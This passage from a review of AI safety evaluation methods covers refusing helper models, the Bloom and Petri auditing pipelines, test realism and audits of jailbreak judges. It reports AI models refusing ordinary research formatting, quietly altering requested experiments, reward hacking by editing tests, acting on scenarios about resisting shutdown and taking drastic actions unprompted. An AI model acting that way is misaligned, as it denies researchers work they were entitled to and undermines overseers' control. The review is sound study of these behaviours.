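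None of these comparisons suggests that smaller models refuse more. They don't show that smaller models refuse less either, because two pairs are too few and the models in each pair may have had different safety training. RefusalBench also provides little evidence about the models that researchers run on a laptop, since the smallest model with its size in its name is Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Testing whether size affects refusal would require models of several sizes with the same safety training.

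The company behind a model mattered much more. After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This estimate is imprecise (95% interval 5.7 to 78) because the study included only four Anthropic models. But the model with the highest overall refusal rate was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

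Some of these refusals may come from a filter around the model rather than the model itself. In the test of system prompts, most of Anthropic's refusals were notices that its service had filtered the content. In the main test, the judges gave the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the result as a measure of the whole service, including any filters. A researcher who gets such a notice can't infer that a smaller model behind the same filter would accept the prompt.

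A model's age had no consistent effect on how often it refused. In the AI Security Institute's scenarios, the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused less than its successors, but GPT-4, which is older still, refused most of Owiredu-Ashley's requests. Refusal policy can also change from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same prompts in RefusalBench, while version 4.7 usually refused 23 more, 21 of them benign, and didn't become more willing on any. If a team upgraded its helper mid-study, the new version could refuse to produce items that the old one would have produced.

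A company can also suspend the account of a user who sends it large amounts of harmful text, even if that text comes from a safety study. An ordinary refusal affects one call, but a suspension leaves every remaining item missing and stops the account's translation and labelling work. Models that run on the researcher's own computers avoid this risk.

### Refusals to format, summarise and label

Helpers should have less reason to refuse to translate, format or label text, because someone else has already written the harmful content, but experience so far is mixed. Souly and colleagues describe asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to format text that described their own test scenarios. It declined on the grounds that this would help research on deception or harmful capabilities. The job required no new scenarios, so the subject of the text was enough to cause a refusal. This single anecdote is not evidence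 of how often such refusals happen.

Cassel and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5.1, which they used to judge experiments that other models had built. In one setting, the experiments searched for inputs that a model would most dislike, and Fable's safety classifier blocked about a third of these experiments. Almost all the blocked items came from that setting, a pattern that a study-wide refusal rate would have hidden. The researchers had to use verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 for the blocked experiments, although they had generally preferred Fable's verdicts on the models' written explanations because a manual review found them more accurate.

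The judges in *ADVERSA* did not have this problem. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 together made about 336 assessments, and every assessment produced a score. Two of Gemini's outputs ended early, but a script recovered the scores. However, most of the replies the judges assessed were refusals, so they read little harmful text. Only four conversations contained a harmful answer, too few to show that these models would reliably label such answers.

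The evidence on whether helpers refuse to write summaries is indirect. Summarising experimental results was one of the activities in the AI Security Institute's scenarios, and refusal rates varied between activities without a clear pattern. A helper that objects to the research may therefore be no less likely to refuse a simple processing task than a writing task. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the helper's objection to the research, researchers would have to ask the same helper to write, translate, summarise and label the same material.

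### Partial refusals that pass as output

A helper can also return a weaker version of what the researcher asked for. Suppose the generator in the Einstein study has to write a student who insists that Einstein failed maths. If it writes one who wonders whether the story is true, the target is under less pressure to agree. The output contains no explicit refusal, so the item still counts towards the yield. If the generator softens mainly the most harmful items, the study underestimates how often the target fails on severe tests.

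RefusalBench's judges labelled a reply an indirect refusal if it deflected the request or answered a modified or narrower version of it. On dual-use prompts, 14.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's replies and 10.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell into this category. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on these prompts is 42.1% if direct and indirect refusals both count. It would be 31.0% under the definition in the paper's methods section, which includes direct refusals and non-responsive replies but not indirect refusals.

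Another category, partial compliance, covers replies that do the task but add caveats and leave out important parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts and refused only 17%. A generator's partial reply might be a test scenario with a warning attached or a vital step missing. Safety training may not have caused every omission. Nine models often gave partial answers and seldom refused outright, and the judges found a safety-related reason in only about a third of those partial answers.

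Sometimes the helper tells the user that it changed the experiment. In another of Cassel and colleagues' settings, the user wanted an experiment that would lie to a model by promising to donate money on its behalf. GPT-5.5 built a version without the lie 94% of the time. Across all six settings, it refused only 0.4% of requests, and when it objected to an experiment, it usually built a different one and told the user. Because that notice is in the reply, a pipeline that saves only the code may run the wrong experiment without anyone noticing.

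Additions to an experiment can also change its measurements. In 29% of cases involving impossible coding tasks, Claude added a way for the tested model to leave, and in 21% it added a monitor that responded to distress, usually by ending the session. Both would reduce the number of distressed messages available to count. A note thanking the model after the session has ended would not affect that number.

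The user's stated purpose affected how often the models made these additions, which a count of refusals would not show. Claude added at least one protection to the test of emotional instability 51% of the time when the user gave no purpose, 59% when the purpose was AI safety and 98% when it was AI welfare. Kimi's rate rose from 21% without a purpose to 71% with the welfare purpose, and GPT-5.5's rose from 6% to 44%.

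A helper's output can also weaken gradually. When Owiredu-Ashley ran conversations of up to 30 rounds, the trained attacker began to abandon its harmful goal after about 15. By rounds 20 to 30, it had stopped pursuing the goal and was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift. It probably happened because the model had trained on single messages and began to imitate the target's polite tone as the conversation grew. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't report how many conversations drifted.

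Like over-answering, drift leaves no gap in the data, because a judge scores the target's harmless reply to a pleasant message as resistance. The target could seem to become safer as a conversation goes on when the attacker has only stopped trying. Owiredu-Ashley cut the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The final experiment didn't include a run without that instruction, so it doesn't show how much each change helped.

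A helper can also make a test item harsher. In the AI Security Institute's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the tested models and also ran the scenarios, with instructions to look for bad behaviour. It sometimes changed an ordinary task, improving a model's maths, into teaching the model to do pupils' homework for them. The tested models sometimes refused the new task, which inflated the refusal rate for ordinary research. Without those instructions, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5, so the instructions don't explain every refusal.

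### The dispute over remedies

The easiest remedy is to explain the research to the helper, which is honest and may clear up a real misunderstanding. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a researcher at the AI Security Institute edit transcripts so that a tested model would believe it was in real use. It agreed after the researcher added a document explaining why the work was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused. In RefusalBench, however, describing the user as an approved researcher didn't make Claude more likely to help.

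A model has good reason to distrust a user's claim to be a researcher, because anyone can type it, and a model that always believed it would help people who lie. Approved access avoids this problem because the company checks the person, so the model doesn't have to judge the claim. When a filter outside the model blocks the work, approved access is also more promising than a better explanation, which may have no effect on the filter. However, it lets companies decide who may study their products. Independent researchers may find approval harder to get, and other teams can't repeat a study without the same access.

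Researchers can also avoid generators by having people write the items, which takes time and exposes the writers to disturbing material, or by using templates, which is faster and involves no model that could refuse. Weidener and colleagues used templates for their 15 openly harmful prompts, inserting entries from biological databases into fixed wording. No model rewrote the results, so no helper could soften them. Reviewers still had to check that each prompt was specific and harmful enough for experts to agree that a model should refuse it. Prompts from the same template resemble each other, however, and a target might respond to the shared wording instead of the request. Templates also work poorly for long conversations, where each message has to respond to the last.

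Owiredu-Ashley prefers a helper trained for adversarial work, arguing that ordinary models refuse too often to be a fair test of a target's resistance. Such a helper could be misused, since it will write attacks for anyone who has a copy. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this risk and withholds the prompts that succeeded, but lists the trained attacker among the materials released. Withholding the prompts offers limited protection if people can use the attacker to write new ones.

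Such training may also be unnecessary for some studies. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary open-weight model, refused only one of 75 attempts at RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts. It is a later version of the model that Owiredu-Ashley trained, and the tasks were different, so it might refuse adversarial writing more often. Researchers could still test an existing model before creating one that carries a greater risk of misuse. A low refusal rate would not show that the model writes good test items.

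Removing every refusal would also remove objections that researchers might want to hear. Kimi declined to train a model to give only contented reports about itself, on the grounds that the training would suppress the signal that welfare audits look for. A human colleague could reasonably raise the same objection. Sonnet 4.5's refusal to format a list of scenarios is much harder to defend, because the list was for a study meant to detect dangerous behaviour.

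Cassel and colleagues warn that a model that never questions its instructions would build harmful experiments on request. But they also see a potential catastrophe if people come to depend on models for safety research, because refusals could then prevent people from correcting the next generation of models. Cassel and colleagues found no case in which a model secretly undermined an experiment. When a model refuses openly, the researcher at least knows which item is missing and can try to write it another way.

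## Studies of pipelines that write and run test scenarios

A helper that never refuses can still change a study's result through the tests it writes. Some of the best evidence comes from Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, which uses language models for every step of a behavioural test. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bloom* how the tool works and what happened when they replaced one helper with another.

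### How Bloom runs a test

The researcher starts by writing a seed, a configuration file that describes the behaviour to measure, lists the models to use and can include example conversations. Among other behaviours, Gupta and colleagues tested delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs, such as the belief that they can talk to their pet by telepathy.

In the understanding stage, a helper reads the seed and describes the behaviour in more detail, including how it might appear in a conversation and why it matters. Bloom passes this description to the later stages to keep the helpers on task and prevent refusals.

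In the ideation stage, a helper writes scenarios that each describe the situation, the user, the target's system prompt and how the behaviour might appear. A scenario for delusional sycophancy might involve a user who wants help writing down the messages their cat sends them.

In the rollout stage, a helper turns each scenario into a conversation. It writes the system prompt and the first message, then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or when the helper concludes that the target has shown the behaviour. In one test with a limit of 25 turns, the helper ended 45% of the conversations too early because it wrongly concluded that the target had shown the behaviour.

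In the judgment stage, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a second judge, the meta-judge, reports on the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. The tests took a few days to design and generate.

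### Checks against known behaviour and human scores

Nobody knows how often a model shows a behaviour like sycophancy, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with a known difference. They used system prompts to give a model one of ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects. For each quirk, Bloom generated 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the same model unprompted, and repeated this three times. Neither the rollout helper nor the judge had access to the prompt that caused the quirk.

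Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the unprompted model already promoted itself about as often as the prompted one.

This was a fairly easy test because the target's instructions and Bloom's definition of the behaviour came from the same description, so the behaviour was strong and matched the definition exactly. The result is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference, but a mild tendency would be harder to find, and the test can't show whether an elicitation rate of, say, 30% is accurate.

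To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12 according to the appendix). They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

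These two models also had an advantage, because the researchers had refined Bloom's prompts by studying the models' mistakes. Another judge might have done better with prompts refined on its own mistakes.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would keep the order, but more transcripts would pass the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often in the low and high groups, and its few large disagreements followed no pattern. When the judges scored the same transcript five times, GPT-5's scores varied much more than those of the Claude models.

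### What changes when the helper changes

Gupta and colleagues then tried four models as the ideation helper. Each wrote 100 questions to test a target for political bias, and another model classified the questions. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Most questions from Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok were requests for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi were about policy.

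The helper's settings also affected the questions it wrote. Adding one example question from each side of the political spectrum made the questions more charged in both directions. Letting the helper search the web, with a suggestion to look at the two main US parties' websites, produced mostly neutral policy questions. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is unclear, because the main text reports no meaningful change but the appendix reports that turning reasoning off balanced the questions almost perfectly.

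As with refusals that remove mostly severe scenarios, a different mix of questions can change the measured bias of the same target.

The rollout experiment isolated the helper's effect better because four helper models played the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, and Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations. One quirk was a tendency to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the rollout helper, the prompted model scored only about 1 point higher than the unprompted one on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher with the other helpers.

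A researcher who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk barely existed. The target, scenarios and judge were the same, so the difference came from how the helper played the user. However, Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was the best at simulating complex technical environments, while Opus 4.1 was the best at drawing out behaviour in conversation.

A target's score depends partly on the helper that tested it, so researchers can't fairly compare two targets tested by different helpers. Using the same helper for both removes that problem, but the helper may still be better at provoking one target than the other.

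Even the helper's reasoning effort can change a ranking. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured their own work when asked to choose the best of several options. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied the helper's reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

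### Petri's auditor and judge

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is designed to find unexpected behaviour, whereas Bloom measures a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. A Petri test begins with a short instruction, or seed. One example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the helper play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and see whether the target supports the user's irrational plans.

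A helper called the auditor carries out the seed. It does the work of Bloom's ideation and rollout helpers, and can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of 14 models with 111 seeds for its first release. Five models each served as auditor and judge, so every target had 555 conversations and 2,775 scores. Averaging over several helpers makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the average still includes the worst helper's mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the target about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of the transcripts.

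The same tests suggest that an auditor can work better on some targets than on others. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at testing Claude Sonnet models. The results also depended on the auditor's system prompt. With an earlier version, o4-mini drew out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors, but with the released version no auditor was clearly the best.

### The problem of unrealistic scenarios

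A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Petri's early transcripts contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before many of the tested models had finished training. The auditor's writing also differed from that of real users, even though it had instructions to use lowercase and make spelling mistakes. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

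Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added a realism check, in which a helper reviews each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The developers also rewrote the existing seeds and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. To test the changes, they measured how strongly the targets' statements showed awareness of being in a test. On Claude models, this evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the realism check and 47.3% with both.

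Making the scenarios more realistic also changed some of the tests. The rewritten scenarios hid opportunities for bad behaviour among ordinary details, and some targets missed those opportunities. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A judge can't easily tell whether a target resisted an opportunity or missed it.

A target can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a different measure, the realism win rate. A judge reads one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the one that looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

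In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues tested whether the target would reward hack by changing tests it had been told not to change. The target had to fix a bug, but one test was impossible to pass. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for building the scenarios. The average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge of realism. The real transcripts were 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions. The 32.8% figure therefore applies to one judge and one set of real transcripts. Another judge might find the tests easier or harder to spot, since DeepSeek v3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 differed greatly in how well they spotted tests in a later comparison.

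The judge also had trouble telling unrealistic scenarios from unpleasant ones. When it compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick harmful conversations as the likely tests. This limits what better materials can achieve. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. In tests of sycophancy, giving the auditor real users' messages as examples hardly helped.

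The more realistic coding tests didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The earlier tests may have been realistic enough to measure this behaviour, or the new ones may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

### When a helper makes the test more realistic

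In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the target to improve the auditor's actions. The auditor proposes an action, the copy criticises its realism, and the auditor revises it. A copy of the target then chooses the most realistic version. The table compares standard Petri with the strongest version of this method that they ran on all 149 seeds.

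| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, with refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The target model both chose the actions and judged the finished transcripts, so some of the gain may reflect that model's own criteria for realism.

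The refined tests also drifted away from their seeds, especially when the target was GPT-5.5. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The tests followed their seeds again only when Opus wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 had taken the seed's purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus. The comparison used only ten seeds, but it shows that a helper can change a test without writing to the target or scoring it.

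The models also behaved differently in more realistic tests. In standard Petri, many of GPT-5.5's worst scores came from drastic actions no one had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and couldn't reach a responsible person. The refined scenarios usually included someone it could reach, and it raised its concerns with them instead. The Claude models were more likely to comply with harmful requests that were part of routine work. How GPT-5.5 compared with the Claude models would therefore depend on how realistic the tests were.

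Another approach is to have the auditor make up less of the test scenario. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and announced Petri 3.0, which includes a version of Bloom and separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change each independently. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the program supplies its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them.

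In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting each test from a recording of a real coding session.

A realism check also adds another helper that can fail. Meridian Labs later had to update the check so that it could handle refusals.

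### Whether the strongest auditor is the best

SimpleAudit is a tool for comparing the safety of models when no suitable benchmark exists, for example in Norwegian public services. Its developers claim that a very strong auditor can make the comparison worse. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested five auditors of different sizes: Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, and GPT-5. The targets were the three smallest Qwen models, each in its normal version and in one with its tendency to refuse removed.

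They first estimated how much each part of the set-up affected the scores, using the four Qwen sizes as auditors and judges. They used partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to the other factors. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Adding GPT-5 as an auditor and judge raised the auditor's share to 0.39.

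The normal models scored lower when the auditor was stronger. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between their scores almost disappeared. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the auditor should be about as capable as the targets, and Simula gives the same advice in its *SimpleAudit* documentation.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a single set of eight Norwegian scenarios, and the paper shows the collapse only in charts. GPT-5 also comes from a different company than the Qwen auditors, so its strength may not be the only cause. The researchers also left out combinations in which the auditor is weaker than its target.

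A comparison within the Qwen family gives mixed support. Gautam and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the normal models from the altered ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, switching from a 35-billion-parameter auditor to a 122-billion-parameter one reduced the separation for all three target sizes. For the smallest target, it fell from 0.97 to 0.89, though the confidence intervals overlap. With the larger judge, switching to the larger auditor didn't consistently reduce the separation.

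Petri's developers say that an auditor's ability limits what it can find. This seems to contradict the SimpleAudit claim, but the two groups have different aims. An auditor that makes every model fail is useful to a researcher looking for failures, but a researcher choosing between models needs their scores to differ. If a strong auditor makes every model fail, researchers could tell it to apply less pressure instead of replacing it with a weaker one.

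Weaker auditors may also write less convincing tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared auditors on three ordinary coding tasks, the large Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic transcripts than the small Haiku 4.5. A team that chooses a small auditor to spread out its scores could therefore make its scenarios easier to recognise as tests.

### Near-duplicates and missing topics

A generator can easily produce a large test set with few distinct ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios for Petri but good at writing variations on an existing seed. Bloom's diversity setting controls what share of the scenarios are distinct. With 50 scenarios and a diversity of 0.2, the helper writes ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.

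Conversations based on the same idea tend to get similar results, especially when the original scenario almost always or almost never provokes the behaviour. Fifty conversations based on ten ideas therefore provide less information than 50 based on separate ideas. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of conversations per idea and r is the correlation between their results. With five conversations per idea and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the 50 conversations are worth about 15 independent ones. If the measured failure rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error grows from 11 percentage points to 20.

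Removing near-duplicates doesn't ensure that a test set covers the whole subject. In Bloom's political experiment, none of the ideation helpers or settings produced many questions about culture, although that was one of the three types the researchers wanted. Combining the questions from all four models would not have filled the gap. Bloom's meta-judge also rates diversity, and its ratings followed the diversity setting closely, but that doesn't show whether it would detect a missing topic.

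### Scenarios that rest on a mistake

Some tests use wrong premises deliberately. SimpleAudit includes 155 questions with nonsensical premises, such as one about the solvency ratio of a list of planned software features, and a good reply challenges the premise. Mistakes by the generator are a problem when the researchers don't notice them.

Petri's developers found such a mistake in their tests of whistleblowing, in which a model reports wrongdoing without being told to. They wanted the target to act independently, but the auditor sometimes gave it the role of an assistant that reports to a user, then asked whether any authorities should know about the problem. If the target then contacted the authorities, it was following a hint, but a judge could have recorded this as whistleblowing.

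The target may also react to the tone of a scenario more than to its facts. In one experiment, Anthropic wrote a scenario in which a company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean, and stated in it that this was safe. Some models still tried to report the company, though less often than when the wrongdoing was real. If a generator accidentally made the secret harmless, the test could produce a convincing but meaningless result.

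Bloom's judge can score conversations for invalidity, lack of realism and the target model's awareness of being tested. In 150 conversations that tested Sonnet 4.5 for bias towards its own work, removing those with high scores for these problems slightly raised the measured bias.

People have checked these pipelines mainly by labelling what the target did. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts for the behaviour under study, and Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 for signs that the target recognised the test. Those labels don't measure how many scenarios contained a mistake. In the YourBench study, however, reviewers checked the generated questions.

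### Fixed and freshly generated test sets

Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time it runs, and its rollout helper adapts to the target's replies. A model is therefore less likely to score well just because its training data contained the test. But two targets never have exactly the same conversation, so some of the difference between their scores comes from differences in the conversations.

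Bloom can also use fixed wording for questions with a single reply. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's normal mode is unsuitable for an experiment that changes exactly one word. In its *Petri Bloom* documentation, Meridian Labs asks researchers to publish the full seed with their results. Others can then use the seed to repeat the procedure, but they may get different scenarios, particularly if a company has since changed the helper model.

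SimpleAudit fixes the scenarios, the auditor, the judge and the number of runs, though the auditor still writes new messages. Gautam and colleagues report that scores settle to within about one point out of 100 after ten runs. That figure is too optimistic because they compared a nine-run average with a ten-run average that included the same nine runs. A single run of a normal model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, which implies an error of nearly 3 points in the ten-run average.

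A fixed set of scenarios gives comparable results, but only for the situations it contains. On four sets of Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 16 points higher than the Gemma 3 model of the same size. On three sets of English scenarios, the gap was 62 points. A Qwen model judged both models, so the gaps may partly reflect a bias toward its own family.

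## Audits of model-assigned labels against human labels

A judge model usually has to extract a verdict from each transcript, regardless of how the pipeline produced it. This is harder than extracting an exam answer, because the verdict doesn't appear in the text and there is no answer key. The only direct way to check the verdicts is to have people label the same transcripts. Bloom's developers did this for 40 transcripts. Two 2026 audits of safety judges used far more human labels, and both found large errors.

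### Three shifts that can mislead a judge

The larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used 100 requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of whether models carry out harmful tasks. The researchers gave these requests to four target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and through several published attacks. They compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four automated judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. People rated each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

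The audit covers three ways a study's replies can differ from the replies developers used to validate the judge. In an attack shift, an adversarial prompt makes the target write distorted text, unlike the harmful replies the judge learned to recognise. In a model shift, the target writes in an unfamiliar style. In a data shift, the subject changes, and subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

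These shifts interact. When the targets received the harmful requests directly, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's. On Llama's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Average accuracy across all judges and requests was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

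The researchers concluded from such results that safety judges do little better than chance. But the classifier also did badly on direct requests, which involve no attack shift. The way the researchers chose the replies may partly explain this.

### Why the coin flip describes contested replies

To save money, the researchers had people label only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, since most replies to harmful requests are plain refusals. For the main comparison of attacks and targets, they also balanced the data, which left 2,746 replies, half of them harmful.

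People rated 1,437 replies in the full set harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%). The paper reverses these percentages, printing 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. A judge that called every reply harmless would score 78.4% on the full set but 50% on the balanced set, so 50% is the baseline there. Balancing can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful replies.

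The filter matters more because every harmless reply in the data is one that StrongREJECT got wrong, and other judges are likely to make more errors on those replies too. In the earlier example, two judges are each wrong on 5% of acceptable replies, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second judge wrongly flags 52.5% of the acceptable replies that the first one flags. If it also catches 90% of harmful replies, its accuracy is 69% on a set split evenly between harmful replies and those flagged acceptable ones, although it is right about 95% of acceptable replies in general.

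The audit therefore shows that judges do badly on contested replies. It doesn't show that they do no better than chance on ordinary ones, and it can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The filter may also help explain why people didn't rate replies from later stages of an attack's optimisation as more harmful, since it had probably already removed most of the refusals from the early stages.

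The corrected percentages do show a serious problem with StrongREJECT. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) claims state-of-the-art agreement with human judgments, but human labellers in this study judged almost four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful to be harmless. Its definition of harm is unlikely to be the reason, because it is stricter than the labellers' definition. StrongREJECT considers how capable a reply is as well as how willing, whereas the labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail. The proportion would be different in a study with another mix of attacks and targets.

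*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used no such filter, also provides evidence for an attack shift. It tested seven judges on 37,660 replies to risky Chinese requests, and two ways of transforming the requests lowered recall for all seven. However, models produced the reference labels, and experts checked only samples of them.

### False positives across many attempts

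Researchers often test the same request many times and count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. Each additional reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the target model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies with independent errors, the chance that the attack still counts as successful after N replies is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is 1% and N is 392, that chance is 98%.

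In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison of two attacks. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 replies to each request and the second only one. The researchers point out that the comparison would be unfair even with a perfect judge, since a target that complies 1% of the time would comply at least once in 98% of tests with 392 replies.

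In practice, a judge's errors on the same request are not independent. A judge may misread one kind of refusal every time and never misread another, so false alarms will affect fewer requests than the formula predicts. They still raise the reported success rate more for attacks that make many attempts. In one example from the Coin Flip audit, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

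That correction ignores missed failures, and it can also be too harsh. Precision is measured per flagged reply, but a request may have several flagged replies, and only one has to be harmful. If precision is 21.6% and errors are independent, five flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply 70% of the time. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

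### One set of replies, four success rates

The second audit measured missed failures as well as false alarms. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Gao also prompted three general models to act as judges, and they had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of 0.06 to 0.65.

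If these replies were the results of a study, the true attack success rate would be 45%, since people considered about 270 of them harmful. The table shows what the study would report with each judge, using counts calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Replies flagged | Correctly flagged | Harmful replies missed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 7 | 53% |
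| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 95 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 223 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 254 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-3B's labels would make the target look almost perfectly safe. Multiplying by precision lowers the classifier's estimate from 53% to 44%, which is close to the true value, but it moves Qwen2.5-7B's estimate further from the true value, from 8.4% to 7.9%.

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over general models for scoring, but the test setup favoured the classifier. HarmBench's developers built it to do well on this set, and Gao ran it with its official prompts. The general models were small and had an untuned prompt. That prompt asked whether the reply complied "by providing harmful content", while HarmBench's rule also counts a clear attempt that gets the content wrong. A general model could therefore have followed Gao's prompt and still disagreed with the human label.

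The prompt may have had a large effect. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), simply matching a reply's opening words gave an F1 of 0.74 on HarmBench's labelled replies. Gao's three general models scored 0.72, 0.29 and 0.11.

Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply also reversed 57% to 100% of the general models' correct flags, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. Gao, the paper's only author, works at a company, Veyon Solutions. The replies and models are public and Gao has released the code, so others can repeat the tests.

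### Why new judges seem more accurate

Developers who introduce a judge model or choose one for a benchmark usually report that it agrees closely with human labels. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B agreed with human experts on more than 90% of replies. HarmBench's classifier agreed on only 78.3%, partly because it wrongly flagged many replies to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

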